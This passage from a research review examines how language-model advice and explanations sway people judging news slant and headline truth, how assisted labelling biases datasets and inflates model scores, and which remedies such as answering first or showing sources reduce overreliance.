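Explanations can improve calibration, as they did for the physicians in the study that DHInsights describes. Steyvers and colleagues found a similar improvement when the explanation's wording matched the model's confidence, but most of their participants knew little about the subject and had to rely on how the explanation sounded.

Thinking that you know a subject may not make you better at judging a model's answers about it. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants what score they would expect on questions in each subject, and compared those who expected more than 50 percent with those who expected less. For GPT-3.5's answers, the first group had an AUC of 0.600 and a calibration error of 0.289, and the second had 0.579 and 0.292. Neither difference is convincing. Political news may be a subject in which many people feel informed but have little practice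 at judging slant in an unsigned paragraph. Wang and colleagues report that confidence rose across all groups of participants.

Trained annotators, such as the two researchers who labelled the Delaware articles, would be a closer parallel to the physicians. But those researchers worked without advice, so we don't know whether GPT-4o's explanations would have made them more confident when their labels were correct.

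## Judging whether news is true when the advice is wrong

Suppose Ana reads a headline saying the senate voted on Tuesday for an $18 minimum wage, and marks it true. She then sees that a language model has labelled it false, and changes her answer. If the senate did vote for $18, her new answer is wrong, however AllSides rates the publisher. When wrong advice changes someone's political label for an article, the new label may still be a reasonable reading of the text, but that is much harder to argue when the question is whether a factual headline is true.

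Professional fact-checkers also disagree about whether some posts are true. In *Fact-check?* (2026), three of them rated 188 social media posts. Grok-3, a version of the chatbot on the social network X, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time. The paper also cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and another assistant, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Most of these users apparently asked because they doubted a post, so they already had a view before they saw the model's answer, as in the two-step design.

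### Wrong labels with and without reasons

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to rate 20 headlines each on a slider from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw advice from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and could change their rating. The researchers randomly assigned some people to see only a label, true or false, and others to see the label with an explanation. Everyone received both right and wrong advice. The paper calls advice "deceptive" if it presents a true headline as false or a false one as true, even if the error was unintentional.

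Adding together the terms of the published regression gives these average ratings after the advice:

| Advice | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right label only | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Right label with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label only | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

Compared with a right label, a wrong label without an explanation raised average belief in false headlines by 0.71 and lowered average belief in true ones by 1.01. Adding an explanation to the wrong label moved each average another 0.25 in the same direction. Adding one to the right label lowered belief in false headlines by only 0.07 and raised belief in true ones by only 0.15. People who saw wrong labels with explanations believed the false headlines slightly more than the true ones.

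Most of the influence came from the label, as it did when people classified photographs of buildings, but the explanations also mattered. People who saw only labels rated true headlines about 1.1 points higher than false ones with the same label, and switching the label changed a headline's rating by about 0.9 points. With explanations, the truth of the headline made a difference of about 0.9 points and the advice made a difference of about 1.2.

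Wrong advice also apparently made people doubt true headlines more easily than it made them believe false ones. With explanations, the average rating of true headlines fell from 3.77 to 2.36, crossing the midpoint from "true" to "false". The average for false headlines rose from 1.61 to 2.64 but stayed on the "false" side.

For true headlines, the paper's text gives larger figures of −1.72 for a wrong label and a further −0.72 for the explanation. Both are interaction terms, and adding the other relevant terms from the regression gives the actual falls in belief, which are 1.01 and 0.25.

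Danry and colleagues also conclude that wrong explanations are more persuasive than right ones, because ratings moved by an average of 0.68 points after wrong explanations and 0.39 after right ones. This difference may have more to do with people's initial ratings. If Ana rates a true headline at 4, a right explanation can raise her rating by at most 1 point, while a wrong one can lower it by 3. Comparing wrong labels with and without explanations avoids this problem, since both groups could change their ratings by about the same amount. That comparison supports the narrower claim that explanations make a wrong label more convincing. The researchers also screened the explanations for quality, so the results describe convincing errors rather than a typical sample of a model's mistakes.

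### Noticing a bad argument

Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if the label must be right whenever the explanation is true. Suppose a model wrongly tells Ana that the report of the vote is false. "The senate did not meet on Tuesday" would be a valid explanation, because a senate that did not meet can't have voted. "Restaurant owners strongly oppose the increase" would be invalid, because it could be true whether or not the vote took place.

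When the model called a false headline true, people's ratings differed depending on whether the explanation was valid, meaning that its reason supported the label. The average rating was about 2.58 after a valid explanation and 2.35 after an invalid one, which is close to the 2.39 for a wrong label with no explanation. An invalid explanation therefore seems to have added nothing to the label's effect. For true headlines that the model called false, validity made almost no difference (2.48 and 2.46). The result for false headlines is statistically significant but not by much (p = 0.02), and the experiment used only 28 headlines.

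The researchers suggest teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. This might help Ana reject the point about restaurant owners, but the claim that the senate did not meet is logical. She can reject it only if she knows, or looks up, when the senate met. People may also judge an argument partly by who they think wrote it. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) asked people to rate the logic of comments on news stories, which were variously described as written by a person, an AI or both. It reports that these descriptions biased people's judgements more than language models'.

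Danry and colleagues found little sign that knowing about a topic protected people when the advice was wrong. They asked participants to rate their own knowledge of each headline's topic. When the model's labels were right, people who claimed more knowledge were better at telling true headlines from false ones. When the labels were wrong and came without explanations, the researchers found no significant further effect of knowledge. They suggest that people who felt knowledgeable may even have been more likely to believe false headlines when the model gave reasons for them.

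That last conclusion goes too far. It rests on another interaction term, 0.18. When the other terms are added, each standard deviation of extra self-rated knowledge went with a change in belief in false headlines of −0.18 after a right explanation and −0.05, close to zero, after a wrong one. Feeling well informed stopped helping people reject false headlines after a wrong explanation, but it didn't clearly make them worse at it. Participants also rated their knowledge after reading the advice, so a confident explanation may have made them feel better informed.

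People who trusted AI more followed wrong labels more, but adding explanations did not have a measurably larger effect on them. Scores on a short test of reflective thinking made no significant difference, although earlier research had linked them to skill at spotting false news.

### Reading the evidence or the explanation

Participants in that experiment saw no evidence except the model's own reasons. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared several kinds of evidence in an experiment with 80 crowdworkers. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. Other crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia articles, not news, to fool readers, so they were unusually hard to judge.

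The experiment had five groups of 16 people. The first saw only the claim. The second saw ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and the third saw an explanation by GPT-3.5, including its verdict. The fourth saw a contrastive explanation, which consisted of two texts by the model side by side, one for the claim being true and one for it being false. The fifth saw both the passages and the ordinary explanation. The model wrote all its explanations with the ten passages as input, and its verdicts were right on 78 percent of the claims.

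On average, the ordinary explanation looked like a good substitute for the passages. People with the explanation were right 74 percent of the time and took about one minute per claim. People with the passages were right 73 percent of the time and took two and a half minutes. With only the claim, people were right 59 percent of the time. The picture changes when the claims are split by whether the model's ordinary explanation gave the right verdict:

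| What people saw | Correct when the explanation was right | Correct when the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Contrastive explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When GPT-3.5's explanation was wrong, people who read it were 35 percent accurate, which is worse than chance and worse than the 49 percent accuracy of people who saw only the claim. The claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong were harder for people even without the explanation, but that doesn't explain why seeing it lowered their accuracy further.

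Whether explanations or passages help more depends on how often the model is right. Compared with passages, explanations raised people's accuracy by 8 percentage points when the model was right and lowered it by 19 when it was wrong. If people kept reacting the same way, they would be equally accurate with either kind of help when the model was right about 70 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only slightly more often than that.

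Contrastive explanations raised people's accuracy from 35 to 56 percent on claims the model had misjudged, but lowered it from 87 to 73 percent on claims it had judged correctly. Accuracy fell on the second group because people had to pick the stronger of two arguments instead of simply adopting the model's verdict, and the model's argument for the wrong side could be convincing. For example, one false claim was that Joe Torre, a former manager of the New York Yankees, ranks third in baseball history for wins. The supporting text repeated that ranking, while the opposing text correctly put him fifth. Without a source, a reader had little reason to prefer either number.

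By the same arithmetic, contrastive explanations would produce better results than ordinary ones if the model was right less than about 60 percent of the time. GPT-4o's advice in the Delaware news study was right less often than that, so arguments for more than one label might have helped there. However, some of Si and colleagues' participants succeeded because one side contained a factual error or because both sides gave the same answer. Ana's snippet contains true facts that support Left, Center and Right, so she would have fewer such clues.

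When the explanation was wrong, people who were given both the passages and the explanation did not do significantly better than people who saw the explanation alone. They evidently read the passages, since they spent 2.7 minutes per claim. One reason may be that the passages and the explanation often failed on the same claims. For about a fifth of the claims, the passages lacked some of the necessary evidence, and the model was right on 68 percent of those claims, compared with 80 percent of the others. A reader who checked a doubtful explanation against the passages would sometimes have found the same gap in the evidence that had misled the model.

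The participants' comments fit the finding about logical validity. In the group with ordinary explanations, about 41 percent of those who correctly rejected a wrong verdict had noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled false the claim that the American politician Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation said he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A reader can catch that error without outside knowledge. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, so the errors that remained would be harder to spot.

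Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their judgements were right. Si and colleagues converted confidence ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and found that the average was above 0.6 even for wrong judgements, except among people who saw only the claim. Reading source passages helped people resist the model's errors, but the two groups that saw passages were also more confident than the two that saw only explanations, whether their judgements were right or wrong.

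With 16 people per group, moderate differences could easily go undetected, and the one-step design hides how many people abandoned a correct answer.

### Doubting true headlines

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger experiment with real political headlines. They recruited 2,159 people to match the American population and showed everyone the same 40 headlines. Half were true and half were false, and half of each kind favoured Democrats. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it.

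Within each of these sets, a control group saw only the headlines, and a second group saw ChatGPT's assessment beneath every headline. A third group could open the assessment by clicking a button, and a fourth saw fact-checks written by people. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, classified 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and the other two as uncertain. It classified only 3 of the 20 true headlines as true, 4 as false and 13 as uncertain.

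The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. Someone who believes 12 of the 20 true headlines and 5 of the 20 false ones has a discernment of 60 − 25 = 35 percentage points. Compared with the control group, discernment was 4.5 points lower among people who saw all of ChatGPT's assessments, a difference that chance could explain, and 18 points higher among people who saw the human fact-checks.

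The human fact-checks helped almost entirely by raising belief in true headlines, by 15.6 points, and barely changed belief in false ones. ChatGPT caught 90 percent of the false headlines but confirmed only three of the true ones, which may explain why it was no help. The comparison is also not entirely fair. The human fact-checks always gave a clear, correct verdict and commented on the publisher's reliability, and the researchers surveyed the people who saw them a year later than the other groups.

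Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in the two false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points. Steyvers and colleagues had found that "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence in a model's answer, but ChatGPT's unsure replies gave no answer for people to doubt. These replies often began by saying that the claim was possible, which may have sounded like mild support to someone inclined to reject the headline. Two headlines are too few to show that unsure replies generally raise belief in false news.

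An even split between true and false headlines also hides how often a warning would be wrong in practice. Suppose 95 of every 100 headlines a person sees are true, and a model makes errors at the rates ChatGPT did. It would correctly label about 4 or 5 of the 5 false headlines as false, but it would also label 19 true ones as false. Roughly four in five of its warnings would be mistaken, and each mistake could make readers doubt real news.

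Letting people choose whether to see ChatGPT's assessments did not improve discernment either. About half the participants opened nearly all the assessments, and the rest opened only a few. People were more likely to believe false headlines whose assessments they had opened, even when ChatGPT correctly called them false. Because people chose which assessments to open, this doesn't show that the assessments caused the belief. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that many had already made up their minds and were looking for confirmation, or wanted to see whether the AI would get it wrong.

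### Newer models and live search

Much of ChatGPT's uncertainty probably came from its training data. The true headlines were more recent than the false ones, so that data was less likely to cover the events they described. DeVerna and colleagues call this the breaking news problem and recommend giving models access to live information. A model that can search the web could find reports of an event on the day it happens.

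In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people discussed headlines and images with a system that combined GPT-4o with Google search. The conversations reduced their belief in misinformation but did not build a lasting ability to tell true from false. In an initial test, the chosen version of the system had judged all eight items correctly. Eight items are too few to estimate its error rate well, since a model that is wrong one time in five would still judge all eight correctly about 17 percent of the time.

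Search also introduces errors, because the model may rely on a bad source. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that GPT-4o's rate of citing non-credible sources reached 4.55 percent on the war in Ukraine. Assistants used slightly more of these sources when the user wrote as someone who believed the claim rather than as a fact-checker. A reader who wants to confirm a false headline may therefore get somewhat worse evidence than one who wants to test it.

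Better models will make wrong advice rarer, but people may not get better at noticing it. If a model were right on 95 percent of claims and people reacted as they did in the experiment by Si and colleagues, those with explanations would judge about 84 percent of the claims correctly and those with passages about 78 percent. Explanations would be the better choice overall, even though people would still accept about two-thirds of the model's errors. They might accept even more, since people who rarely catch a model in a mistake have less reason to keep checking.

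### Judging who wrote an article

Fake news can also mean news written by a machine. The students in Fu and Hanaki's experiment estimated how much of each article a person had written. This is a factual question with a recorded answer, but it is separate from whether the article is true, because both people and programs can write accurate or false articles.

The students gave ChatGPT's advice nearly twice the weight of a fellow student's (0.592 against 0.326), although the two were almost equally accurate. If two estimates are equally good and their errors are unrelated, it makes sense to average them, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. By that standard, the students gave ChatGPT slightly too much weight, but the gap arose mainly because they gave their peers too little. In the later sessions, they gave linguists' advice a weight of 0.551, which is also close to an even split.

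On an accuracy scale where 1 is perfect, students' scores rose from 0.703 to 0.734 with ChatGPT's advice and from 0.713 to 0.727 with advice from peers. Both groups finished with slightly higher scores than their advisers, so combining two opinions worked better than either alone.

Students in Fu and Hanaki's study also tended to give more weight to more accurate advice, although nobody told them which advice that was. Participants in the Delaware news study showed almost no ability to do this. A numerical estimate may be easier to judge, because a student who finds an article plainly incoherent can dismiss an adviser who thinks a person wrote all of it. Fu and Hanaki also paid students according to their accuracy, which gave the students a reason to take care.

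Relying heavily on ChatGPT was a disadvantage when its estimate was poor, because its advice was then less likely than a peer's to improve the answer. Students who expected the source of their advice to be good at the task relied on it more, but those who often used ChatGPT in daily life did not. Students' reliance didn't change over the 30 rounds, perhaps because they saw no results until the end. The machine-written text came from GPT-2, which is far weaker than current models, so students and ChatGPT might not do as well on text from current models.

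### Why a checkable answer gave so little protection

The experiments differ in ways that affect what they can show:

| | What people judged | Source of model advice | Answered before the advice? | Had other evidence to check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danry and colleagues | Headlines | GPT-3 | Yes | No |
| Si and colleagues | Claims from Wikipedia | GPT-3.5 | No | In two of the five groups |
| DeVerna and colleagues | Political headlines | GPT-3.5 | No | No |
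| Fu and Hanaki | Share of human-written text | GPT-4 | Yes | Only the article |

Wrong advice had effects of similar size in three of the studies. Danry and colleagues report that people's ratings were 14 percentage points less accurate after wrong explanations than before any advice. Wrong explanations also lowered accuracy by 14 points in the experiment with Wikipedia claims, and belief in true headlines fell by almost 13 points when ChatGPT called them false. These figures are close partly by chance, because the three scores measure different things. In the Delaware news study, the share of labels that matched the reference fell by 8 points after wrong advice. People were no better protected from wrong advice when the question had a factual answer.

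Whether advice helped overall depended largely on its accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) notes in a reanalysis of the data that ChatGPT was right on 52 percent of the headlines if "unsure" counts as wrong. Its advice did not improve discernment. Advice of similar accuracy brought no improvement in the Delaware news study either. With advice that was right 78 percent of the time, people's accuracy rose by 15 points. Differences in the tasks may have contributed, but people would gain little in any of them from a model that is right about half the time.

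When a question has a factual answer, people can use the evidence to resist wrong advice, but only if they can reach it while they are deciding. Someone who sees only a headline and a model's explanation can verify the answer no better than Ana could verify her political label. The Wikipedia passages helped people resist wrong verdicts but added a minute and a half per claim, which comes to an extra hour for an annotator with forty headlines to label.

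## What assisted labelling does to a dataset

Ana's labels go into a file with everyone else's, and the people who use that file rarely know which labels she would have chosen on her own. They may count the labels to describe the news, train a model on them, or use them to test how well a model labels articles. A few hundred changed labels in a large dataset would do limited harm if the changes went in all directions, but annotators who see the same model's advice may all change their labels in the same direction.

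### Reviewing a model's suggestions

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, in which 410 crowdworkers produced more than 7,000 annotations. They labelled 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about the pandemic and vaccines, and 200 from a similar series in Boston. They could give each excerpt any number of labels, such as "Family & Friends" or "Mistrust or Skepticism", from a fixed list of 20 for New York and 41 for Boston.

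Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. A control group worked without help. Three other groups saw GPT-4's labels for the New York excerpts. One saw them as a line of text, another saw the same line with a note that the suggestions came from AI, and the third saw them already highlighted in the answer form. The researchers repeated the plain-text version with suggestions from Llama 3.1, an openly available model, and again with the Boston excerpts.

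The suggestions didn't make annotators faster on average. In Boston, they took 84 seconds per excerpt with suggestions, including the time for the extra question, and 72 seconds without. On the New York excerpts, people with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better.

About 12 percent of answers to the built-in comprehension checks were wrong, with no significant difference between the groups. But the researchers had chosen questions whose answers nearly everyone agreed on in a trial run, so the results could show whether people had stopped reading, not whether they had given up their own view of a difficult excerpt.

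Annotators adopted a large share of the suggested labels. For the New York excerpts, the table shows the proportion of a model's suggested labels that annotators also chose. The first column uses GPT-4's labels.

| Annotators who had to agree | Suggestions hidden | GPT-4's suggestions shown | Llama's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
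| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing GPT-4's labels. At the usual threshold of three annotators, the three differ by only six points, so disclosing that the suggestions came from AI can't have discouraged many people from accepting them. Unanimous agreement was most common when the labels were already highlighted.

The suggestions also changed what the dataset appears to show. Unassisted annotators applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 New York excerpts, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text applied it to 19. A health department reading the first set would conclude that hardly anyone mentioned data as a reason for their vaccine decision. In the second set, data came up as often as the wish to get back to normal.

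Some of the extra labels may have been correct, since people choosing from 20 labels will overlook a few. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels sentences by what they reveal about the speaker, a model found labels that annotators had missed, such as "vegetarian" for an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" Schroeder and colleagues compared assisted labels with those of an unassisted crowd, not with experts' labels, so they can't tell whether people accepted the extra labels because they were correct or just because the model suggested them. They caution that specialists might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers do.

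Annotators were much more selective in *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), where they marked which words play which role in the situation a sentence describes. They accepted only 7 percent of the machine's annotations unchanged and discarded 20 percent. About 65 percent of the final annotations were machine suggestions they had partly kept and improved. The task may explain some of this, because an annotator can keep the correct parts of a detailed suggestion, while Ana can only accept or reject the label "Right".

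### Testing a model on labels it influenced

Researchers often measure a model by comparing its labels with people's. Schroeder and colleagues did this with the F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 and Llama 0.44 against labels from people who worked unassisted. Each model averaged 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The researchers scored the same model labels both times, so the increase came from changes in the human labels.

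GPT-4's score rose most on "Health Education & Support", from 0.20 to 0.76. Schroeder and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 interpreted this label differently than people did. If so, the low score was a useful warning, and assisted labelling removed it by leading annotators to adopt the model's interpretation.

Annotators who correct a model's labels to save time can end up testing the model against answers it influenced, which nobody would recommend. For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 texts to see how reliable the model was. Labelling without the model's answers took them about 50 percent longer and lowered agreement only slightly, so they went back to correcting the model's labels for another 160 texts. The small drop suggests that the model's answers had limited influence there, although 40 texts and two people are weak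 evidence that it would stay limited.

Testing a different model on the assisted labels would not fully solve the problem. When Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama against GPT-4's labels, Llama averaged 0.62, well above its score against people's unassisted labels. Labels that GPT-4 has influenced will therefore probably inflate Llama's score as well as GPT-4's.

The Delaware news study shows how this could happen with political news. GPT-4o's labels matched 61.3 percent of participants' initial labels and 71.8 percent of their final ones, although participants' initial and final labels each matched the reference labels in 173 of 372 decisions. If a research team published only the final labels as the human standard, GPT-4o would score more than 10 percentage points higher than it would against the initial labels, and 22 points higher than it does against AllSides' ratings of the publishers.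 It would be marked correct on 127 of the 188 labels where it differs from those ratings.

A model with more persuasive explanations would also look like a better labeller. Agreement with GPT-4o rose by 5 percentage points in the Brief group and by 16 in the Detailed group. A company that compared the two formats by how often reviewers ended up agreeing with GPT-4o would choose Detailed, even though the initial labels give no reason to think GPT-4o's labels were better in that group.

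Label counts would not reveal the problem either. Wang and colleagues' precision and recall figures imply that participants gave roughly 91 Left, 190 Center and 91 Right labels before the advice, and 85, 190 and 96 after it. Agreement with the model rose by 10 points, but the totals hardly changed because, unlike in the New York data, the changes mostly offset one another.

Assisted labels can also undermine statistical methods that estimate how coverage leans by combining a model's labels with a small human sample. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) notes that these methods can't fix systematic errors in the human labels. Suppose a model labels 40 percent of articles Right, and careful readers working alone would label 30 percent Right. A sample of their labels would show that the model's figure is 10 points too high. If the readers see the model's labels first and choose Right for 36 percent,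 the correction shrinks to 4 points. The resulting estimate would be less accurate, but its margin of error would probably be smaller because the two sets of labels differ less.

### Agreement among annotators

Before trusting a set of labels, researchers usually check inter-rater agreement, which is how often annotators give the same item the same label. The simplest measure is a percentage, but it can mislead because two annotators who answer Center almost every time will agree almost every time, even if neither reads the articles.

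Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement in the data with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose Ana and a colleague label ten snippets and disagree on four, so their observed disagreement is 0.40. Together they used Center ten times, and Left and Right five times each. Two labels drawn at random from those twenty would differ about 66 percent of the time. Their alpha is 1 − 0.40 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.39, although they agreed on 60 percent of the snippets.

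An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. The version for ordered labels, which suits political leaning, counts Left against Right as a bigger disagreement than Left against Center. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) describes alpha as key to validating human judgements when interpretations vary. Social scientists commonly look for an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8.

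In the Delaware news study, participants' average alpha was 0.18 before the advice and 0.28 after it. When Wang and colleagues calculated alpha separately for each group, both started at 0.20 and rose to 0.29 with Brief explanations and 0.32 with Detailed ones. The alpha values are averages over news topics, with about six people labelling three stories on each, so the results for single topics are erratic, ranging from −0.15 for a story about Hungary's prime minister visiting Kyiv to a perfect 1 for one about a UN court ruling on Israeli settlements. The column headed "IRR" (inter-rater reliability) in one of the paper's tables gives the percentage agreement with GPT-4o, not alpha.

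A rise in alpha normally suggests better data, assuming that people who work separately agree mainly because they saw the same thing in the text. Advice gives them another reason to agree. Suppose five people label Ana's snippet Left, Center, Center, Right and Right, so that only two of the ten possible pairs agree. All five then see "Right" from the model, and the person who chose Left and one who chose Center switch to it. Now six of the ten pairs agree. That increase is the same whether the publisher's rating is Right, in which case the number of matching labels doubles from two to four, or Center, in which case it halves from two to one.

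*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* lists as a drawback of alpha that it does not distinguish systematic bias from random error. In the Delaware news study, agreement rose but matches to the reference labels did not, and most of the changed labels moved to GPT-4o's answer. The model's influence on the annotators is therefore the likelier explanation for the higher agreement, though a second reading may also have brought some people's labels closer together. Schroeder and colleagues argue that researchers who treat agreement among assisted annotators as a good sign need to be confident that the model's suggestions are more correct than people's own judgements.

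Averaging over many labels partly cancels out random mistakes in opposite directions, but not mistakes that annotators pick up from the same model. Hiring more annotators to review the same advice will not remove these shared mistakes.

### When disagreement is worth keeping

If three annotators working alone choose Center for Ana's snippet and two choose Right, the split marks the snippet as borderline. If all five see the same advice and then choose Right, the dataset records the snippet as a clear case. An editor who sends split decisions to a second panel will not send this one, and a model trained on the dataset will learn to label similar articles Right with high confidence.

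Annotators may also disagree about political leaning because of who they are. Wang and colleagues cite research that traces disagreement on such tasks to people's values and experiences, and they treat it as meaningful variation rather than noise. Readers with different politics may disagree about whether the restaurant owners' complaint is slanted or just relevant. Researchers could study that difference in a dataset that keeps both answers, but not in one that records only the answer readers accepted from a model.

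Disagreement can also expose poor instructions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) sets out the hypothesis that annotators disagree because the text or the written instructions are ambiguous, in which case clearer instructions should lead them to agree more. Broad definitions like the ones Ana works with probably cause disagreement, but if everyone adopts the model's answer, nobody has a reason to clarify them.

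A model can't reliably reconstruct the annotator disagreement that assisted labelling removes. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared large models with much smaller ones trained on several people's labels for each item. The smaller models predicted disagreement better in every test on emotions and in two of the four other tests. But they need independent human labels for training, which assisted labelling would no longer supply.

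Not all disagreement is worth protecting. The two trained researchers who labelled the Delaware articles without advice reached an alpha of 0.93. They had advantages that participants lacked, but clashing values are unlikely to account for the whole gap between 0.93 and 0.18. Haste and inexperience probably explain much of it, and a dataset is better off without such disagreement. Advice that matches the reference label half the time is a poor way to remove it, because people will give up considered judgements along with careless ones.

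### Where assisted labelling works well

The case for assistance is much stronger when the model is usually right and an annotator can check each answer against a source. Medical researchers do this kind of task when they review earlier studies and copy details, such as the number of participants, from each paper into a table. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the model's answers matched human extraction on 91 percent of items in one review and 89 percent in another. Including checking by a person, each study took less than 14 minutes, 22 minutes less than extraction by hand.

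*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* reports a small randomised trial in which every extracted answer was correct, with or without a model's help. Assistance saved an average of 7.9 minutes, but the trial was too small to rule out chance as the explanation.

Being able to check the answers doesn't make up for a weak model. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, which covers health economics research, AI-assisted extraction was right on only 73 percent of items on average, and a quarter of the cost figures were wrong. A reviewer would have to check nearly everything, so the tool would save little time. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, found precision and recall of about 90 percent for two AI tools, but 4 percent of the extracted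 data was invented. They propose that an AI tool replace one of the two people who normally extract the data, and that this person instead compare the tool's version with the other person's and settle the differences.

Models may also be good enough to help with some interpretive tasks. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a model labelled evaluative language more accurately than trainee linguists and about as well as a senior researcher. The paper recommends testing model accuracy again for each task. GPT-4o would have failed such a test in the Delaware news study, where it matched the reference labels about as often as the participants did and far less often than the trained researchers.

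Many news labelling tasks are more like data extraction than like judging political leaning. Ana can tell from the text of her snippet whether it quotes a supporter of the minimum wage, which law it concerns and what figure it gives. If the model gets one of these wrong, she has a fair chance of noticing, and so does anyone who audits the dataset later.

*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) relies on audits of this kind for its reference labels for clinical trial plans. The researchers combined human and AI annotations and had a language model settle the differences. Human experts then reviewed the cases in which that model had low confidence, plus a random sample of the rest, which can catch mistakes the model made with high confidence. An expert can check a sampled item against the trial's own document, but can check a label like Ana's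 "Right" only against another reader's opinion.

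## Ways to reduce misleading changes

Showing annotators no advice would prevent every misleading change. In the Delaware news study, it would have avoided 18 misleading changes but also lost the 16 changes in which people switched to the reference label on GPT-4o's advice. A useful remedy has to make people reject wrong advice without making them reject correct advice just as often, and it has to be quick enough to repeat for thousands of articles. It can come before the advice, change the form of the advice, help people as they decide, or select articles for a second reader.

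### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept a recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos presented it as a way to reduce overreliance on AI. A tool can delay its advice or hide it until the person has chosen an answer. Bo and colleagues point out that the two-step design is therefore a form of cognitive forcing.

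All the Delaware participants answered before seeing the advice, but when the advice was wrong they still changed 18 of their 48 matching labels. The study had no comparison group that saw the advice from the start, so we can't tell how many more labels people would have changed if they hadn't answered first.

Answering before seeing the advice takes an extra reading, and people may then keep a wrong label. The Delaware participants did so in 43 of the 59 disagreements in which GPT-4o's label matched the reference. But however people react to the advice, the dataset still has their initial labels, and an editor who later finds that the advice was poor can go back to them.

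Wang and colleagues suggest that the tool could remind Ana that she chose Center with a confidence of 5, and that it could ask her to guess the model's label before revealing it. They expect the guess to help her judge her own certainty, but they did not test either idea.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether links to sources protect people better than explanations do. The 308 participants, all in the United States, each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from "Theta", a fictional assistant whose explanations the researchers had generated with ChatGPT.

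Theta answered half the questions correctly. Each response included an explanation, three links, both or neither. Each participant saw each of these four combinations once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. The last two columns below cover only the questions Theta got wrong.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Own confidence (1–7) | Time spent |
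|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 4.92 | 53 seconds |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 5.47 | 63 seconds |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 5.43 | 83 seconds |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 5.61 | 86 seconds |

Explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. Sources without an explanation lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and seem to have raised agreement with right ones by 6 points. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant, though Kim and colleagues do not list the rise for right answers among their significant results. Adding an explanation to the sources eliminated most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers.

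People agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong. The researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's errors matched what many participants already believed. The rows are therefore more useful for comparison with one another than for estimating how often people accept errors in general.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and people opened a source in only 26 percent of the cases where they could. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but when Theta was wrong, those who clicked still answered correctly only 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who didn't click. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the sources alone may not account for this gap.

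When Theta was wrong, people were also more confident if its answer came with sources than if it came alone. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer seem more credible. Links in an annotation tool might therefore make people more confident in a wrong label, even if nobody opens them.

People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent when it didn't). Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the response about Brazil, Theta answered yes but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. The lower agreement fits what participants told Si and colleagues about how they had caught GPT-3.5's mistakes.

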